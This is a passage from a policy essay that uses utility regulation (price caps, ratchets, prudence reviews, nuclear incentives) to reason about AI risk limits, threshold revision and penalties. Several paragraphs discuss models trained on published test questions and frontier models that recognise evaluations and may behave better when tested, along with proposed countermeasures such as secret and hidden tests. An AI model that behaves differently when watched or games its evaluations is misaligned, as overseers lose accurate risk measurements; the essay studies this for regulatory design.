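A penalty can make such cuts unprofitable. If a utility saves $5 million by trimming fewer trees and this adds ten minutes to the average customer's yearly outages, the utility loses money under any penalty above $500,000 a minute. Deciding what a minute without power is worth is harder. After a blackout in London in 2003, Ofgem introduced penalties and rewards for the company that ran the national transmission network. It based them on a value of £33,000 per megawatt-hour of undelivered electricity, about ten times the value implied by the scheme for local networks. According to Joskow, Ofgem chose the amount to get managers' attention, because it thought the true cost of lost power was very difficult to estimate.

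### What an AI measure could reward

These cases suggest that firms supply what the formula counts and may neglect what it leaves out. That lesson probably applies to AI, but the specific result about capital does not automatically apply, because it depends on a regulator that lets firms earn a return on equipment. An agency setting a risk limit would not do that, so Averch and Johnson's model does not imply that such a limit would make developers build too many data centers. The agency could create a similar problem if it rewarded spending, for example by giving faster reviews to developers with larger safety budgets. Developers would then have a reason to choose an expensive safeguard over a cheaper one that worked equally well.

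A more likely problem is that developers would concentrate on the tests that count toward their risk estimates. Suppose a company has 100 safety researchers, and its estimate depends only on tests for cyberattacks and biological weapons. Moving 20 researchers from monitoring customers' use of its models to preparing for those tests could improve the estimate but leave the company slower to notice harms that nobody had thought to test for.

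Developers could also tune their models to tests they already know. Suppose a model gives unsafe answers to 5 percent of a test's published questions. After the developer trains it on those questions, the rate might fall to 0.5 percent, while the rate on new questions of the same kind falls only from 5 to 4 percent. The agency would see a 90 percent drop in unsafe answers when the real drop was 20 percent. This can happen without any intent to deceive, since published questions can end up in training data.

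Risk can also move outside the measured category. If the limit applies to a model on its own, a developer could pass and then sell the model with software that lets it run code and use websites. If it applies only to products on sale, the developer could keep a more dangerous model for internal use. The smog program suggests that the total can also stay within the limit while the danger shifts to people less able to protect themselves.

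A further problem is that an AI model, unlike a power line, may behave differently when it is being tested. The UK AI Security Institute reported in *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) that frontier models were becoming harder to oversee, and that a recent one usually considered during testing that it might be in an evaluation. This doesn't prove that the model behaved differently as a result. But if a model does behave better when tested, the measured risk will be too low even if the developer reports every result honestly.

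### How a weak standard can reduce safety

A safety standard can also change how companies divide the work of making a product safe. *The Backfiring Effect of Weak AI Safety Regulation* (Laufer, Kleinberg and Heidari, 2025) models a developer that builds a general-purpose AI system and a second company that adapts it for a particular use. The regulator can set a minimum safety level for either company or both. The developer chooses how much safety to provide first, and the second company then decides whether to add more.

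In the simplest version, a safer product earns more revenue, and the companies agree beforehand what share of it each will get. The cost of adding safety rises with the square of the amount added. Either company can withdraw, in which case neither earns anything.

In an invented example, each company receives 1 for every unit of safety in the final product and pays *x*² to add *x* units. Without regulation, each company adds 0.5 units, because adding more would cost it more than it would earn. The final product has a safety level of 1.

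Suppose the regulator requires a final safety level of at least 0.8 but puts the duty only on the adapter. If the developer adds nothing, the adapter has to supply all 0.8 units. It still makes a small profit, so it stays in business. The developer does better than before because it collects its share of the revenue without paying for any safety. The rule has reduced the final level from 1 to 0.8.

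| Minimum safety required | Developer adds | Final level | Developer's profit | Adapter's profit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.5 | 1.0 | 0.75 | 0.75 |
| 0.8 from the adapter | 0 | 0.8 | 0.80 | 0.16 |
| 1.2 from the adapter | 0.1 | 1.2 | 1.19 | 0 |
| 0.6 from the developer and 1.2 from the adapter | 0.6 | 1.2 | 0.84 | 0.84 |

A stricter rule for the adapter raises safety but takes away the adapter's profit. Rules for both companies raise safety and leave both better off than with no regulation, because neither can leave the safety work to the other. In one of Laufer and colleagues' examples, with three adapters, a rule that applied only to adapters reduced safety in two of the three uses.

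They show that a weak rule for the adapter can backfire whenever the developer would have invested in safety without the rule and the adapter would have made a profit. The first condition matters because a weak rule can't reduce the developer's investment if the developer would have invested nothing anyway. In the simple version, companies invest in safety because customers pay for it. Customers may pay for a medical chatbot that makes fewer mistakes, but they have less reason to pay for protection against a disaster that would mostly harm other people.

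The model also assumes that the regulator can measure safety exactly and impose strict penalties for falling short. It includes only one developer, so it leaves out competition between developers. Its results are a reason to be careful about rules that cover only the companies using an AI model, but they have less bearing on the American state laws described earlier, which put their main duties on the developers of frontier models.

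### Checks before adopting a measure

An agency could start by giving a small team a few weeks and a budget to improve a model's score without making the model safer, and paying a bonus for each method that works. Outside researchers and rival developers could take part too. If the team can halve the measured risk by rewording instructions or training on the published questions, the agency should fix the measure before any developer has to meet it.

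The agency should also keep some tests secret and write new ones regularly. In the tuning example, 1,000 new questions would produce about 40 unsafe answers, compared with five on the published set, a gap that would be hard to explain by chance. To look for models that recognize tests, evaluators could hide some test tasks among ordinary work and compare the results with those from obvious tests. They could also compare test results with records of real use, if the developer had removed customers' private information. Matching results would be only weak reassurance, because a model might recognize the hidden tests too.

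The agency can run another check with little more than a spreadsheet. It calculates the measure for the same services under several arrangements: one model, ten specialized models, a model sold with separate software, and a model that another company adapts. If the measured risk falls when only the arrangement has changed, developers will have a reason to rearrange their products. The agency should also work out who would be responsible for each safeguard, and whether the rule would let one company leave that work to another.

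The agency could apply the draft measure to older models to see whether those with better scores had caused fewer incidents. Serious incidents are rare, so the agency would learn little about catastrophes this way, but it might find that the measure is unrelated even to common failures. It would have to adjust for how many people used each model, because a popular model will probably produce more incidents.

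Finally, the agency should list what the measure leaves out and track some of it. For a limit based on cyberattack tests, it might track reports of other misuse, the number of people monitoring deployed models and the time the developer takes to fix a known flaw. The agency needs to start collecting these figures before the limit takes effect so it can tell whether they get worse afterward. If one does, the agency could add a penalty for it, as some utility commissions did for power cuts, and run the same checks on the penalty.

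## Revising the number

Any number an agency fixes for several years will gradually go out of date. Economists call the delay before the agency changes it regulatory lag. Some lag is useful, because a firm that can keep its savings until the next review has a reason to look for them. If the agency changes the number whenever the firm finds savings, the number stays current but the firm may stop looking for them.

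### How a regulator can discourage improvement

Suppose a utility spends $100 million a year and a price cap lets it collect $100 million. It could manage on $90 million, but only through constant effort that is worth $6 million a year to its managers and never appears in the accounts. The table shows its gain, in millions of dollars, under two rules:

| Regulator's rule | What the utility does | Year 1 | Year 2 | Total |
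|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cap stays at $100 million | Saves in both years | 4 | 4 | **8** |
| Cap follows last year's spending | Saves in both years | 4 | −6 | **−2** |
| Cap follows last year's spending | Waits until year 2 to save | 0 | 4 | **4** |

If the cap follows spending, the utility does best by wasting $10 million in the first year. This is the ratchet effect, in which firms hold back good performance because the regulator will use it to set a harder target. Customers pay $200 million over the two years under either rule, so the stricter one doesn't save them money.

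An AI developer could face a similar choice. Suppose an agency sets a limit of 2 percent on how often attackers can get past a model's safeguards in its tests, and one developer knows how to reach 1 percent. If reaching 1 percent would lead the agency to demand it of the developer's next model, which might be harder to protect, the developer has a reason to stop at 2 percent.

### The telephone price cap

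American long-distance companies pay local telephone companies an access charge for connecting calls. In 1991 the Federal Communications Commission (FCC) put a price cap on the largest local companies' charges. Each year the cap rose with inflation and fell by an offset, the amount by which the FCC expected these companies' productivity growth to exceed that of the whole economy. With 3 percent inflation, an offset of 3.3 percent lowered the cap by 0.3 percent a year, and an offset of 6.5 percent lowered it by 3.5 percent.

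| Decision | Minimum offset | Basis |
|---|---|---|
| 1990, for prices from 1991 | 3.3 percent | Average of two productivity studies, plus 0.5 |
| 1995 | 4.0 percent | The same studies without the data for 1984, plus 0.5 |
| 1997 | 6.5 percent | New estimates for 1986 to 1995, plus 0.5 |
| 2000 | 6.5 percent | Industry settlement |

*Bell Atlantic Telephone Companies v. Federal Communications Commission* (1996), a ruling by the federal appeals court for the D.C. Circuit, describes the early evidence. One study found that productivity had grown 3.5 percent a year since 1984, when the Bell System gave up its local businesses, and the other found growth of 2.1 percent a year since 1928. The FCC averaged the two figures and added half a point so that customers would share the gains it expected from price caps.

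The FCC worried that 3.3 was too low, so it also limited profits. A company whose return passed a set level had to give back half the excess through lower prices, and everything above a second level. The FCC expected this to happen rarely, but by 1993 all seven regional Bell companies had passed the first level.

In 1995 the local companies submitted a study that put their productivity growth at 2.3 percent. MCI, a long-distance company that paid the charges, put it at 5.9 percent. The FCC thought it needed to do more work before choosing a permanent figure, so it set an interim one by going back to its 1990 evidence and dropping the data for 1984, an outlier it had kept over strong objections. This raised the first 1990 study's result from 3.5 to 5.0 percent and the offset to 4.0 percent. Companies that had used the 3.3 percent offset also had to lower their future caps by 0.7 percent for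 each year they had used it. The court upheld the changes because the FCC had explained why it changed its mind.

The FCC's next annual estimates ranged from −0.5 percent for 1986 to 8.8 percent for 1990. Depending on the starting year, the average up to 1995 was between 5.2 and 6.1 percent. AT&T, another long-distance company, produced averages of 6.2 to 7.3 percent. The FCC treated anything from 5.2 to 6.3 percent as reasonable, chose 6.0 and again added half a point. Each tenth of a point changed the industry's access charges by $23 million, so charges differed by about $250 million between the top and bottom of the FCC's reasonable range.

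In *United States Telephone Association v. Federal Communications Commission* (1999), the D.C. Circuit rejected every reason the FCC had given for choosing 6.0. The FCC had discounted the low figure for 1986 as improbable without showing that it was wrong. It had relied on an upward trend since 1992, although the estimates had risen and fallen before. It had given weight to AT&T's figures after rejecting the parts of AT&T's method that made them different. The extra half point also needed a new explanation, because the estimates now included years under price caps.

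The court found that the FCC had to explain 6.5 better, not that the number was too high. The law firm WilmerHale pointed out that the local companies had won but still had to use 6.5, because the court put its ruling on hold while the FCC worked on a replacement.

The FCC then adopted a settlement that four large local companies had proposed with AT&T and Sprint. The FCC's announcement of May 31, 2000, *Monthly Minimum Usage Charges Eliminated for Immediate Savings for Consumers*, put the reduction in access charges at $3.2 billion and said the new terms would last five years. The offset stayed at 6.5, but it now set how fast per-minute charges would fall to agreed targets, such as 0.55 cents for the regional Bell companies, instead of measuring productivity. In 2001 another appeals court asked the FCC to justify using 6.5 for this new purpose. The FCC replied in its *Order on Remand* (2003)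 that the figure was already in use, that companies on both sides had proposed it, and that nobody had suggested a different one.

The rise from 3.3 to 6.5 percent seems to have been mostly a correction. The FCC's later estimates average 5.2 percent both for the five years before price caps and for the first five years under them. So the companies had probably not sped up much, and the first offset had been too low from the start. To the companies, though, the rise may have looked like a ratchet, with the FCC tightening the cap because they were making good profits.

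MCI wanted the FCC to recalculate the caps as if the new offset had applied since 1991. The FCC went back only one year, to avoid weakening the companies' incentive to improve. The D.C. Circuit agreed that price caps work only if firms believe their efficiencies "will not come back to haunt them".

### Britain's iron gas pipes

Britain's Health and Safety Executive, which regulates gas safety, used to require gas companies to remove a set length of old iron pipe. It relaxed this rule before an eight-year price control began in 2013, letting the companies remove the riskiest pipes first and maintain some of the others instead of replacing them.

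Ofgem still based the companies' allowances on the old, more expensive approach. CEPA thought Ofgem might not have been able to set credible new figures in time, but criticized it for providing no way to revisit the allowances later. After four years the companies had done 2 percent less work than planned and spent about 20 percent less, yet all were on track to meet their targets for reducing risk. They expected to underspend by nearly £1.4 billion over the eight years and to keep more than 60 percent of that.

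The rule change caused only part of the underspend. Wages and materials had also cost less than expected, and some companies had started with smaller, cheaper pipes. That left the more expensive work for the next price control, so customers risked paying for it twice unless Ofgem adjusted the next allowances.

Ofgem could have used a reopener, a rule that lets a regulator change a number before its scheduled review when a stated event occurs. For example, it could have promised to reset the allowances once it had two years of cost data under the new safety rule. The companies would then have had less reason to cut costs during those two years, but customers would not have paid for an outdated rule for eight years.

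### Four ways to revise a number

Regulators often combine several methods of revision:

| Method | Who can start a revision | Whom it tends to favor |
|---|---|---|
| Fixed cycle | Nobody before the set date | Whoever gains from the old number |
| Automatic formula | Nobody, because new data change the number | Neither side, unless one can influence the data |
| Reopener | Whoever the rule names | Whoever can apply |
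| Profit limit | Nobody, because the firm's results trigger it | Customers, if the number was too generous |

A fixed cycle prevents a utility from putting off a rate case while its costs fall, but it works badly if the regulator bases the new number on old data. For the period starting in 2015, Ofgem set targets for unplanned power cuts using data that ended in early 2013, and several electricity companies were already beating the targets when they took effect. The companies earned about £185 million a year in rewards during the first two years, although some of that was for real improvements.

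Ofgem used a formula to set each year's target for planned power cuts, taking the company's average over the three years ending two years earlier. If a company permanently cuts its planned outages by a minute, it gets the full reward for two years, two-thirds in the third year, one-third in the fourth and nothing after that. If it improves for only one year, it later loses the whole reward through tougher targets. So a formula can create a ratchet too, though a predictable one. It doesn't create one when the firm can't influence the data. For example, according to Oxera's *RIIO-3 Final Determinations*, the interest costs that Ofgem allows from 2026 to 2031 follow a 14-year average of bond yields.

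A company usually learns that something has changed before its regulator does, and it will use a reopener when the change costs it money. It has no reason to apply for one when its allowance is too high, as the gas companies' allowances were. Reopeners therefore favor companies unless the regulator and customers' representatives can use them too. Ofgem considers reopeners increasingly valuable to consumers in electricity transmission, where planning now moves faster and projects often last longer than a five-year price control.

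A profit limit helps even if nobody knows why the number is wrong, but it weakens a company's reason to cut costs. Under the FCC's 1995 rules, a company with an offset of 4.0 gave back half of any return between 12.25 and 16.25 percent and everything above that, so it gained nothing from further savings once its return reached 16.25 percent. The FCC abolished the limit in 1997 for this reason, and because companies could avoid it by shifting costs between services. Ofgem still limits unusually high and low returns.

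An AI agency could use test results much as utility regulators use profits. If a model's safeguards failed more often than a set rate in the agency's own tests, stricter rules could apply until the next review.

### Who can revise the numbers in AI law

A compute threshold can become too high as better algorithms let developers train dangerous models with less computation, or too low when some models above it turn out to pose little risk. The European Commission can amend the EU's threshold in response, according to *Legal Considerations for Defining “Frontier Model”*, a paper from the Institute for Law & AI. It can also classify a model below the threshold as posing systemic risk, on its own initiative or after an alert from a scientific panel. The Commission decides when a change is necessary and doesn't need developers' agreement.

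California's *SB 1047*, which the governor vetoed in 2024, would have given similar power to a state agency that would have updated the definition of a covered model every year. In an earlier version of the bill, the definition would have partly updated automatically, because it covered any model likely to perform as well as one trained with 10²⁶ operations in 2024. Legislators replaced that test with a minimum training cost of $100 million, which would probably have excluded more models as computing became cheaper.

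SB 53 gives state officials less power. Legislators removed the attorney general's power to adjust which developers the law covers, according to the California Assembly Privacy and Consumer Protection Committee. Instead, the state's Department of Technology recommends changes, and Future of Privacy Forum's *California's SB 53* explains that only the Legislature can adopt them. Morrison Foerster's *California Enacts AI Safety Transparency Regulation* (2025) reports that the first recommendations are due by January 1, 2027, and new ones every year after that.

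Those recommendations concern which models and developers the law covers. Developers still choose their own thresholds for catastrophic risk. The law firm Mayer Brown (2025) notes that large developers must review their safety frameworks at least once a year and publish any material change within 30 days, with a justification. The public would therefore learn that a developer had loosened a threshold, but only after the change.

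Arnold and Bernardo (2025) argue in *Draft Report of the Joint California Policy Working Group*, their comments on an early version of the California report, that updating may be the most important part of an AI law. They recommend regular reviews by a named agency with enough experts to make quick changes between reviews. To reassure legislators who fear that the agency will extend its own powers, they suggest writing the law's purpose into the definition and limiting updates to that purpose.

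### Anthropic's changes to its own thresholds

Anthropic's original safety policy set required safeguards for each level of capability. According to GovAI's *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, the company committed to pause development and deployment if it could not put adequate safeguards in place before a model reached the next level. It dropped that commitment in version 3.0, on February 24, 2026.

Anthropic (2026) gave several reasons. Its thresholds were more ambiguous than it had expected. Its models passed most of the quick tests of biological knowledge, so it could no longer argue that the risk was low, but the results did not show that the risk was high. The company supported a longer laboratory trial, but such studies take so long that more powerful models are available by the time they end. Governments had also moved slowly, and one company might be unable to achieve the strongest safeguards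 alone.

Anthropic considered defining those safeguards so they would be easy to meet, but decided this would undermine the policy's intent. Instead, it separated its own plans from its recommendations for the whole industry. It now publishes nonbinding safety goals, and it reports on risk every three to six months, with outside review in some circumstances.

Competition also mattered. One executive argued against unilateral commitments "if competitors are blazing ahead", according to Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development*. Mowshowitz reports in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3* that many outsiders who follow Anthropic closely think it broke its commitments, and that some concluded such promises from any AI company are worthless.

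Anthropic's reasons are plausible, especially the difficulty of interpreting the tests. But the pause would have mattered most when stopping was expensive and rivals kept going. A company that can withdraw its commitment in that situation gives the public little protection.

The company has also made smaller changes, which Anthropic (2026) lists in a public log. In October 2024, after finishing one round of tests three days late, it extended the time between rounds from three months to six and said this would avoid rushed work. In April 2026 it clarified that its threshold for AI-accelerated research requires AI to double the pace of progress in AI capabilities, not just researchers' productivity. Anthropic said this did not significantly change the policy, but the threshold is probably harder to meet than one based on productivity, because more productive researchers may still have to wait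 for computing power.

In November 2026 Anthropic announced that it had met this threshold. Zinner (2026) compares the company's documents in *Derived from Lagging Indicators*. In an earlier filing for its stock market listing, Anthropic said it "may imminently meet" the threshold. On November 9 it reported that Claude Mythos 5.2 did not meet the threshold, though the assessment was uncertain. In a filing the next day, it said it had met the threshold, citing its expectations for later models and how fast its work was advancing overall. Zinner points out that the last two statements don't contradict each other, because the first assesses one model and the second is partly a forecast about Anthropic's research as a whole.

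Five days before the filing, METR had published its estimate that Anthropic's pace on some tasks had roughly doubled. Acting on a forecast makes sense because waiting for proof from a finished model could leave too little time to prepare. But outsiders can't easily check what a company expects from models it hasn't built, and Anthropic was no longer committed to pausing if its safeguards fell short.

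In *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, Mowshowitz (2026) criticized an October version of the filing. He reads the filing to mean that Anthropic's business plan depends on AI that improves AI, and that the company will not slow down unless the whole industry does. If he is right, Anthropic's investors are counting on the same acceleration that its safety policy treats as a danger.

### Whether a number can last for years

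Utility regulators can leave a number alone for several years because their mistakes grow slowly. If a regulator misjudges productivity growth by one percentage point a year, prices are off by about 5 percent after five years. An AI threshold could become outdated much faster. Suppose that each year better algorithms halve the computation needed for a given capability. After five years, a model just below a fixed compute threshold could be as capable as one that would have needed 32 times as much computation when the threshold was set. If the halving takes six months, the factor is 1,024.

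A five-year cycle therefore looks unworkable for compute thresholds and for most capability thresholds, but it could still work for the risk limit. If the public will accept no more than a 1-in-10,000 yearly chance of some disaster, better models are no reason to accept more. The agency could keep that limit for five years and revise the capability thresholds and tests that support it every six months. Developers already revise their policies that often. Anthropic, for example, published four versions of its policy between February and May 2026.

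Separating the two schedules would also weaken the ratchet. A developer with unusually good safeguards would know that the agency could update its tests but would not tighten the risk limit until the scheduled review. At that review, the agency could rely on results from the whole industry, much as the FCC used industry-wide productivity. If five developers counted equally, one that reduced its failure rate by a percentage point would lower the average by only 0.2 points. However, the agency might have to wait years before requiring a cheap improvement that one developer had already made.

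The FCC chose an offset of 6.5 percent in 1997 and was still explaining it in 2003, so the agency would need a faster process. The interim offset of 1995 is a better example, because the FCC corrected a known error while it worked on the permanent figure. The law should also settle what happens if a revision is late. SB 1047 would have kept the old compute threshold if the agency missed its first deadline, so anyone who preferred that threshold would have gained from delay. A stricter interim threshold would give developers a reason to help the agency finish on time.

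### Triggers that developers do not control

Between scheduled reviews, some events should reopen a threshold whether or not developers want it. The European scientific panel is one precedent. The other triggers below are proposals based on the weaknesses of reopeners in rate regulation:

- **Reported harm.** Hospitals, banks or a government cybersecurity agency report an incident above a stated size in which an AI model played a part.
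- **The agency's own tests.** A model's safeguards fail more than twice as often as the developer forecast, or new models pass nearly every question in a test, so that it no longer separates dangerous models from safe ones.
- **A downloadable model.** Someone releases a free model with an ability that the agency had assumed only a few companies could provide.
- **An expert warning.** An independent scientific panel reports that a threshold no longer matches the risk it stands for.
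- **A petition.** A public advocate shows that new evidence would probably change the number.

Statements to investors could also trigger a review. A company can get into legal trouble for misleading its shareholders, so it has some reason to be accurate. But it still chooses the wording, and it might disclose less if an admission like Anthropic's automatically led to a review.

The agency should publish a short list of triggers in advance, because developers can't plan around a number that is always under review. A trigger should normally open a review with a deadline instead of changing the threshold automatically. If the danger is urgent, the agency could impose a temporary threshold that expires unless the review confirms it.

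Developers should be able to request a review too, for instance when a test overestimates the danger. They would have to prove their case, and the existing threshold would apply until the agency decided.

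## Penalties and court review

When a utility fails to meet its obligations, its commission can order refunds, fine it, or refuse to let it charge customers for its mistakes. A refusal can cost shareholders billions of dollars. The company can then ask a court to throw out the penalty or the number it was based on.

### Making shareholders pay

A utility normally recovers the cost of a power plant from customers over several decades. If the commission finds that managers wasted part of the money, it can leave that part out of the rate base, so shareholders never get it back. Regulators call this a disallowance.

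Disallowances became a national issue in the 1980s, after utilities built nuclear plants that ran far over budget. Burns (1985) traced most prudence cases of the period to cost overruns, abandoned plants and excess capacity. Burns also objected to calling a plant or a cost imprudent, because only a decision can be prudent or imprudent. A commission therefore has to identify a decision, such as starting or continuing to build a reactor, and judge whether it was reasonable given what managers knew at the time.

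A hypothetical plant costs $3 billion instead of the planned $2 billion. Unforeseeable new safety rules added $600 million, and managers added $400 million by ignoring their engineers' warnings about a faulty design. Under a prudence test, customers pay $2.6 billion and shareholders lose $400 million.

Some states applied a stricter test, under which customers pay only for plant that is "used and useful". JW Associates (1988) describe the dispute over this test. Supporters argued that shareholders would make the company run efficiently if they bore the risk of lost sales. Opponents replied that utilities had given up the chance of above-average profits in return for a reasonable opportunity to recover prudent costs, so penalizing them in hindsight broke the bargain.

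Pennsylvania refused to let Duquesne Light recover $35 million it had spent on four nuclear plants that it later abandoned. The US Supreme Court upheld the refusal in 1989, even though the state's regulators had found the company's decisions prudent. But the Court warned that a state could violate the Constitution if it switched between tests for what utilities may recover, so that investors bore the losses on bad plants but never received the gains on good ones.

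Under a settlement over California's Diablo Canyon plant, PG&E would probably recover only about $3.5 billion of the $5.5 billion construction cost, a commission attorney told the Los Angeles Times (1989). In 1987, the Louisiana commission disallowed part of Gulf States Utilities' $3 billion investment in the River Bend plant. The company appealed the decision up to the Louisiana Supreme Court in *Gulf States Utilities v. PSC*.

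Refunds are harder to order after the fact. In *Federal Power Commission v. Hope Natural Gas Co.* (U.S. Supreme Court, 1944), federal regulators had found that Hope overcharged one customer by $3.2 million in 1940, but they had no legal power to order a refund. Ohio households had some protection because their local distributor was collecting disputed charges under bond. An AI agency could similarly require developers to deposit money before releasing a model.

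An AI agency would have good reason to copy prudence review. Even a developer far above its risk limit will usually get through a year without a catastrophe, so an agency that punished only accidents would almost always let it off. Dated records of what the developer knew would let the agency judge the decision to release. They would also protect a careful developer that had bad luck.

### Fear of the regulator

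Penalties also affect future investment. Because a utility can't move its lines once it has built them, a regulator that promised a good return is tempted to lower prices afterward. A utility that expects this will not build. Economists call this a commitment problem, because both sides would be better off if the regulator could bind itself to its promise.

Jamison writes in *The Economic and Political Realities of Regulation* that politicians faced this temptation when they negotiated prices directly with utilities, before states created commissions. He argues that commissions based prices on accounting data to control the regulator rather than the utility. A commission that has to start from recorded costs can't easily push prices far below them.

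Lim and Yurukoglu (2018), in *Dynamic Natural Monopoly Regulation*, estimated the size of the problem. They modeled American electricity distribution from 1990 to 2011, with utilities that look ahead and regulators that can't make binding promises about future prices. When they simulated regulators that could, the value of the utilities' capital rose by about 60 percent and power outages fell by 18 percent. Their summary, *Infrastructure investment and regulation*, published by Microeconomic Insights, puts American outages at about 145 minutes a year per customer, so each customer would lose power for about 26 fewer minutes a year.

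Lim and Yurukoglu also found that commissions with more Republican members approved higher returns. Utilities in those states invested more and had fewer outages, but they lost more electricity on the way to customers. Lim and Yurukoglu think these commissions monitored costs less closely. In their simulation, the most conservative regulators achieved about half the improvement that full commitment would bring. A regulator can therefore reassure investors by approving higher returns, but customers may pay for some waste.

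In 2011, Illinois tried to commit by statute, with a law that bypassed the usual rate case. The law authorized Commonwealth Edison, which serves the Chicago area, to invest $2.6 billion, partly to cut outages by 20 percent. Investment by Illinois utilities then rose compared with that of neighboring utilities.

These findings seem to conflict with Dunkle Werner and Jarvis's evidence that allowed returns are too high and encourage utilities to invest too much capital. Both could be right, since a utility may build too much of one thing and too little of another. Investors may also demand some of the extra return because they fear what a future commission might do. The 60 percent figure comes from a simulation and depends on how well the model captures what utilities expect.

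The nuclear disallowances offer a more direct test. Even well-run utilities should have stopped building if commissions were seizing money from companies that could no longer leave, but they had less to fear if commissions were punishing bad management. Thomas Lyon and John Mayo studied utility investment in this period and concluded in 2005 that the disallowances did not reflect opportunism by regulators.

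A disallowance can also make overinvestment worse. *Disallowances and overcapitalization in the U.S. electric utility industry* shows this with a model in which the penalty lowers the return on investment and so, in some cases, strengthens the Averch-Johnson effect. The invented utility from the earlier example built $13.3 billion of plant when it could earn 10 percent. If its commission disallowed a tenth of everything it built, it would earn 10 percent on only nine-tenths of its capital, or 9 percent overall, and would build $16.7 billion. Real shareholders would also fear losing the disallowed money, which would discourage overbuilding. The example is still a reason to penalize particular decisions instead of disallowing a fixed share of every project.

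Regulators can also be too lenient. A commission may hesitate to bankrupt a city's only electricity company because someone still has to run the wires, and the company knows this. Customers kept paying for the V.C. Summer reactors after the project failed. An AI agency could face the same problem if hospitals and government offices came to rely on one developer's model.

The concern about arbitrary punishment probably applies only partly to AI. A developer that has spent $1 billion training a model can't recover the money if the agency then tightens the limit, so it may spend less on the next one. Less investment in power lines hurts customers, but slower development of dangerous models might be acceptable or even welcome. Less investment in safeguards would be bad in either case, and a developer has little reason to build an expensive safeguard for a rule it expects to change.

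### Sharp cut-offs at nuclear plants

By 1990 several states were rewarding or penalizing utilities based on how well their reactors performed. Many used the capacity factor, a plant's output as a share of what it could have produced at full power. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), which regulates reactor safety but not electricity prices, worried that a utility close to its target might keep a reactor running when it needed repairs. The NRC explained why in its July 1991 policy statement, *Possible Safety Impacts of Economic Performance Incentives*.

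The NRC objected most to sharp thresholds, where a utility that narrowly missed its target had to pay much or all of the cost of replacement power. It recommended a fairly broad "null zone" around the target with no reward or penalty. It also wanted states to measure performance over long periods, for example with a rolling average of three or four years.

A hypothetical reactor is on course for a yearly capacity factor of 70.1 percent when engineers find a fault. Repairing it would require a four-day shutdown, which would lower the figure to 69.0 percent.

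| State's rule | Penalty for stopping to repair the fault |
|---|---|
| $20 million for any result below 70 percent | $20 million |
| $1 million for each point below 70 percent | $1 million |
| No penalty between 65 and 75 percent | None |

The sharp threshold also stops discouraging further decline once a plant has missed it. A utility whose plant has fallen to 65 percent pays the same $20 million if the plant falls to 50 percent.

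The NRC was also concerned about states that tied money to its inspection scores. It meant the scores to draw attention to underlying problems, and feared that utilities would look for quick ways to improve their scores instead of fixing those problems.

Most of the state commissions that commented defended their programs, saying that sensible incentives did not harm safety, and many said they did not use the features the NRC disliked. New York's commission gave no penalty or reward for performance near the industry average and used a sliding scale outside that range. North Carolina's did not automatically penalize a utility that missed its target if the utility could show it had run its reactors prudently. PG&E pointed to its Diablo Canyon settlement, which made it bear the risk of breakdowns and long outages for 28 years and so gave it a reason to maintain the plant.

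The NRC itself believed that incentive plans had not yet affected safety much. Chilk (1990) writes in *Policy Statement on Economic Performance Incentive Regulation and Associated Monitoring Activities* that the NRC's chairman doubted the policy statement was necessary. The warning therefore rests mostly on reasoning about incentives. That reasoning is persuasive because a utility under the first rule in the table would save $20 million by delaying the repair.

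### Graded penalties and hard stops

A sharp cut-off would be even less fair for AI models, because chance affects their test results. If the agency set a limit of 2 percent on safeguard failures and checked it with 10,000 independent attacks, a model with a true failure rate of 1.9 percent would have nearly a one-in-four chance of failing, and a model at 2.1 percent would have about the same chance of passing. With a large fixed fine, chance would largely determine which developers close to the limit were fined. If the charge instead rose gradually from zero at 2 percent, a slightly unlucky result would add little to it, and any reduction in a failure rate above 2 percent would save the developer money.

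Graded charges work less well when the harm is irreversible. A developer worth $200 billion can't pay for a $1 trillion catastrophe. If a release has a 1-in-1,000 chance of causing one, the expected harm is $1 billion, but the developer's expected bill is at most $200 million. A developer that expected to earn $500 million from the release would gain from it, even though society would lose. To charge the full $1 billion in advance, the agency would need to know the probability, which it can't measure well. Above some level of danger, the agency should stop the release.

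Nuclear regulation combines the two approaches. The NRC accepted sliding financial incentives but did not want any incentive to keep a plant running when safety required a shutdown. An AI agency could likewise use rising charges and tighter restrictions for smaller violations, and suspend a model that exceeded a higher danger level.

A hard stop is still a sharp threshold, so a developer close to it would have a strong reason to hide a bad result. The agency should run the decisive tests itself. It could also promise a quick retest after a repair and smaller penalties for developers that report a problem before the agency finds it.

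### Fines in the AI laws

California's SB 53 caps fines at $1 million per violation. New York's RAISE Act allows up to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones. The EU AI Act lets the European Commission fine providers of general-purpose models up to 3 percent of worldwide annual revenue or €15 million, whichever is higher. The table applies these limits to two invented developers:

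| Law | Developer with $500 million in revenue | Developer with $50 billion in revenue |
|---|---|---|
| SB 53, one violation | $1 million (0.2 percent) | $1 million (0.002 percent) |
| RAISE, first violation | $1 million (0.2 percent) | $1 million (0.002 percent) |
| EU AI Act | €15 million | $1.5 billion (3 percent) |

The larger developer takes in $1 million about every ten minutes. California could count several violations, but the fines for even 100 of them would come to only 0.2 percent of the developer's annual revenue. Bad publicity or a lawsuit might worry the developer more. Under SB 53, the state can fine a developer for failures such as not reporting an incident, making a false statement or breaking its own framework, but not for exceeding a public risk limit, because the law doesn't set one.

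The chance of being caught matters as much as the size of the fine. A developer with a one-in-ten chance of paying a $1 million fine has an expected loss of $100,000. The independent audits under Illinois's SB 315 could make violations easier to find.

Withholding permission to deploy would be a much stronger sanction. If a model would earn $5 billion a year, each day of delay would cost its developer about $14 million in revenue. This loss grows with the value of the product, so legislators wouldn't have to guess a suitable fine. Requiring permission would also put the burden of proof on the developer.

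None of the three state laws requires approval before release. The version of RAISE that New York's legislature passed in 2025 would have banned the release of a model that created an unreasonable risk of critical harm, but the final law left out the ban. The EU AI Act comes closer because the Commission can ask providers to restrict, withdraw or recall a general-purpose model, and can fine them if they refuse, but providers don't need its permission to release one.

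A power to block releases would still not cover models that a developer uses only internally, and nobody can recall a model that thousands of people have downloaded. An agency might also hesitate to withdraw a widely used model, for the same reason that commissions avoid bankrupting utilities. It could more easily block a new version while customers keep using the old one, or turn off the most dangerous functions. Developers would need a fast appeal, since a mistaken suspension would cost them money every day it lasted.

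### How much courts defer

*Hope*, which gave American regulators much of their freedom to choose a method, began as a dispute over a price cut. The Federal Power Commission ordered Hope to reduce its yearly revenue by about $3.6 million. The two sides disagreed about both halves of the calculation:

| | Company | Commission |
|---|---|---|
| Rate base | $66 million | $33.7 million |
| Return | 8 percent | 6.5 percent |
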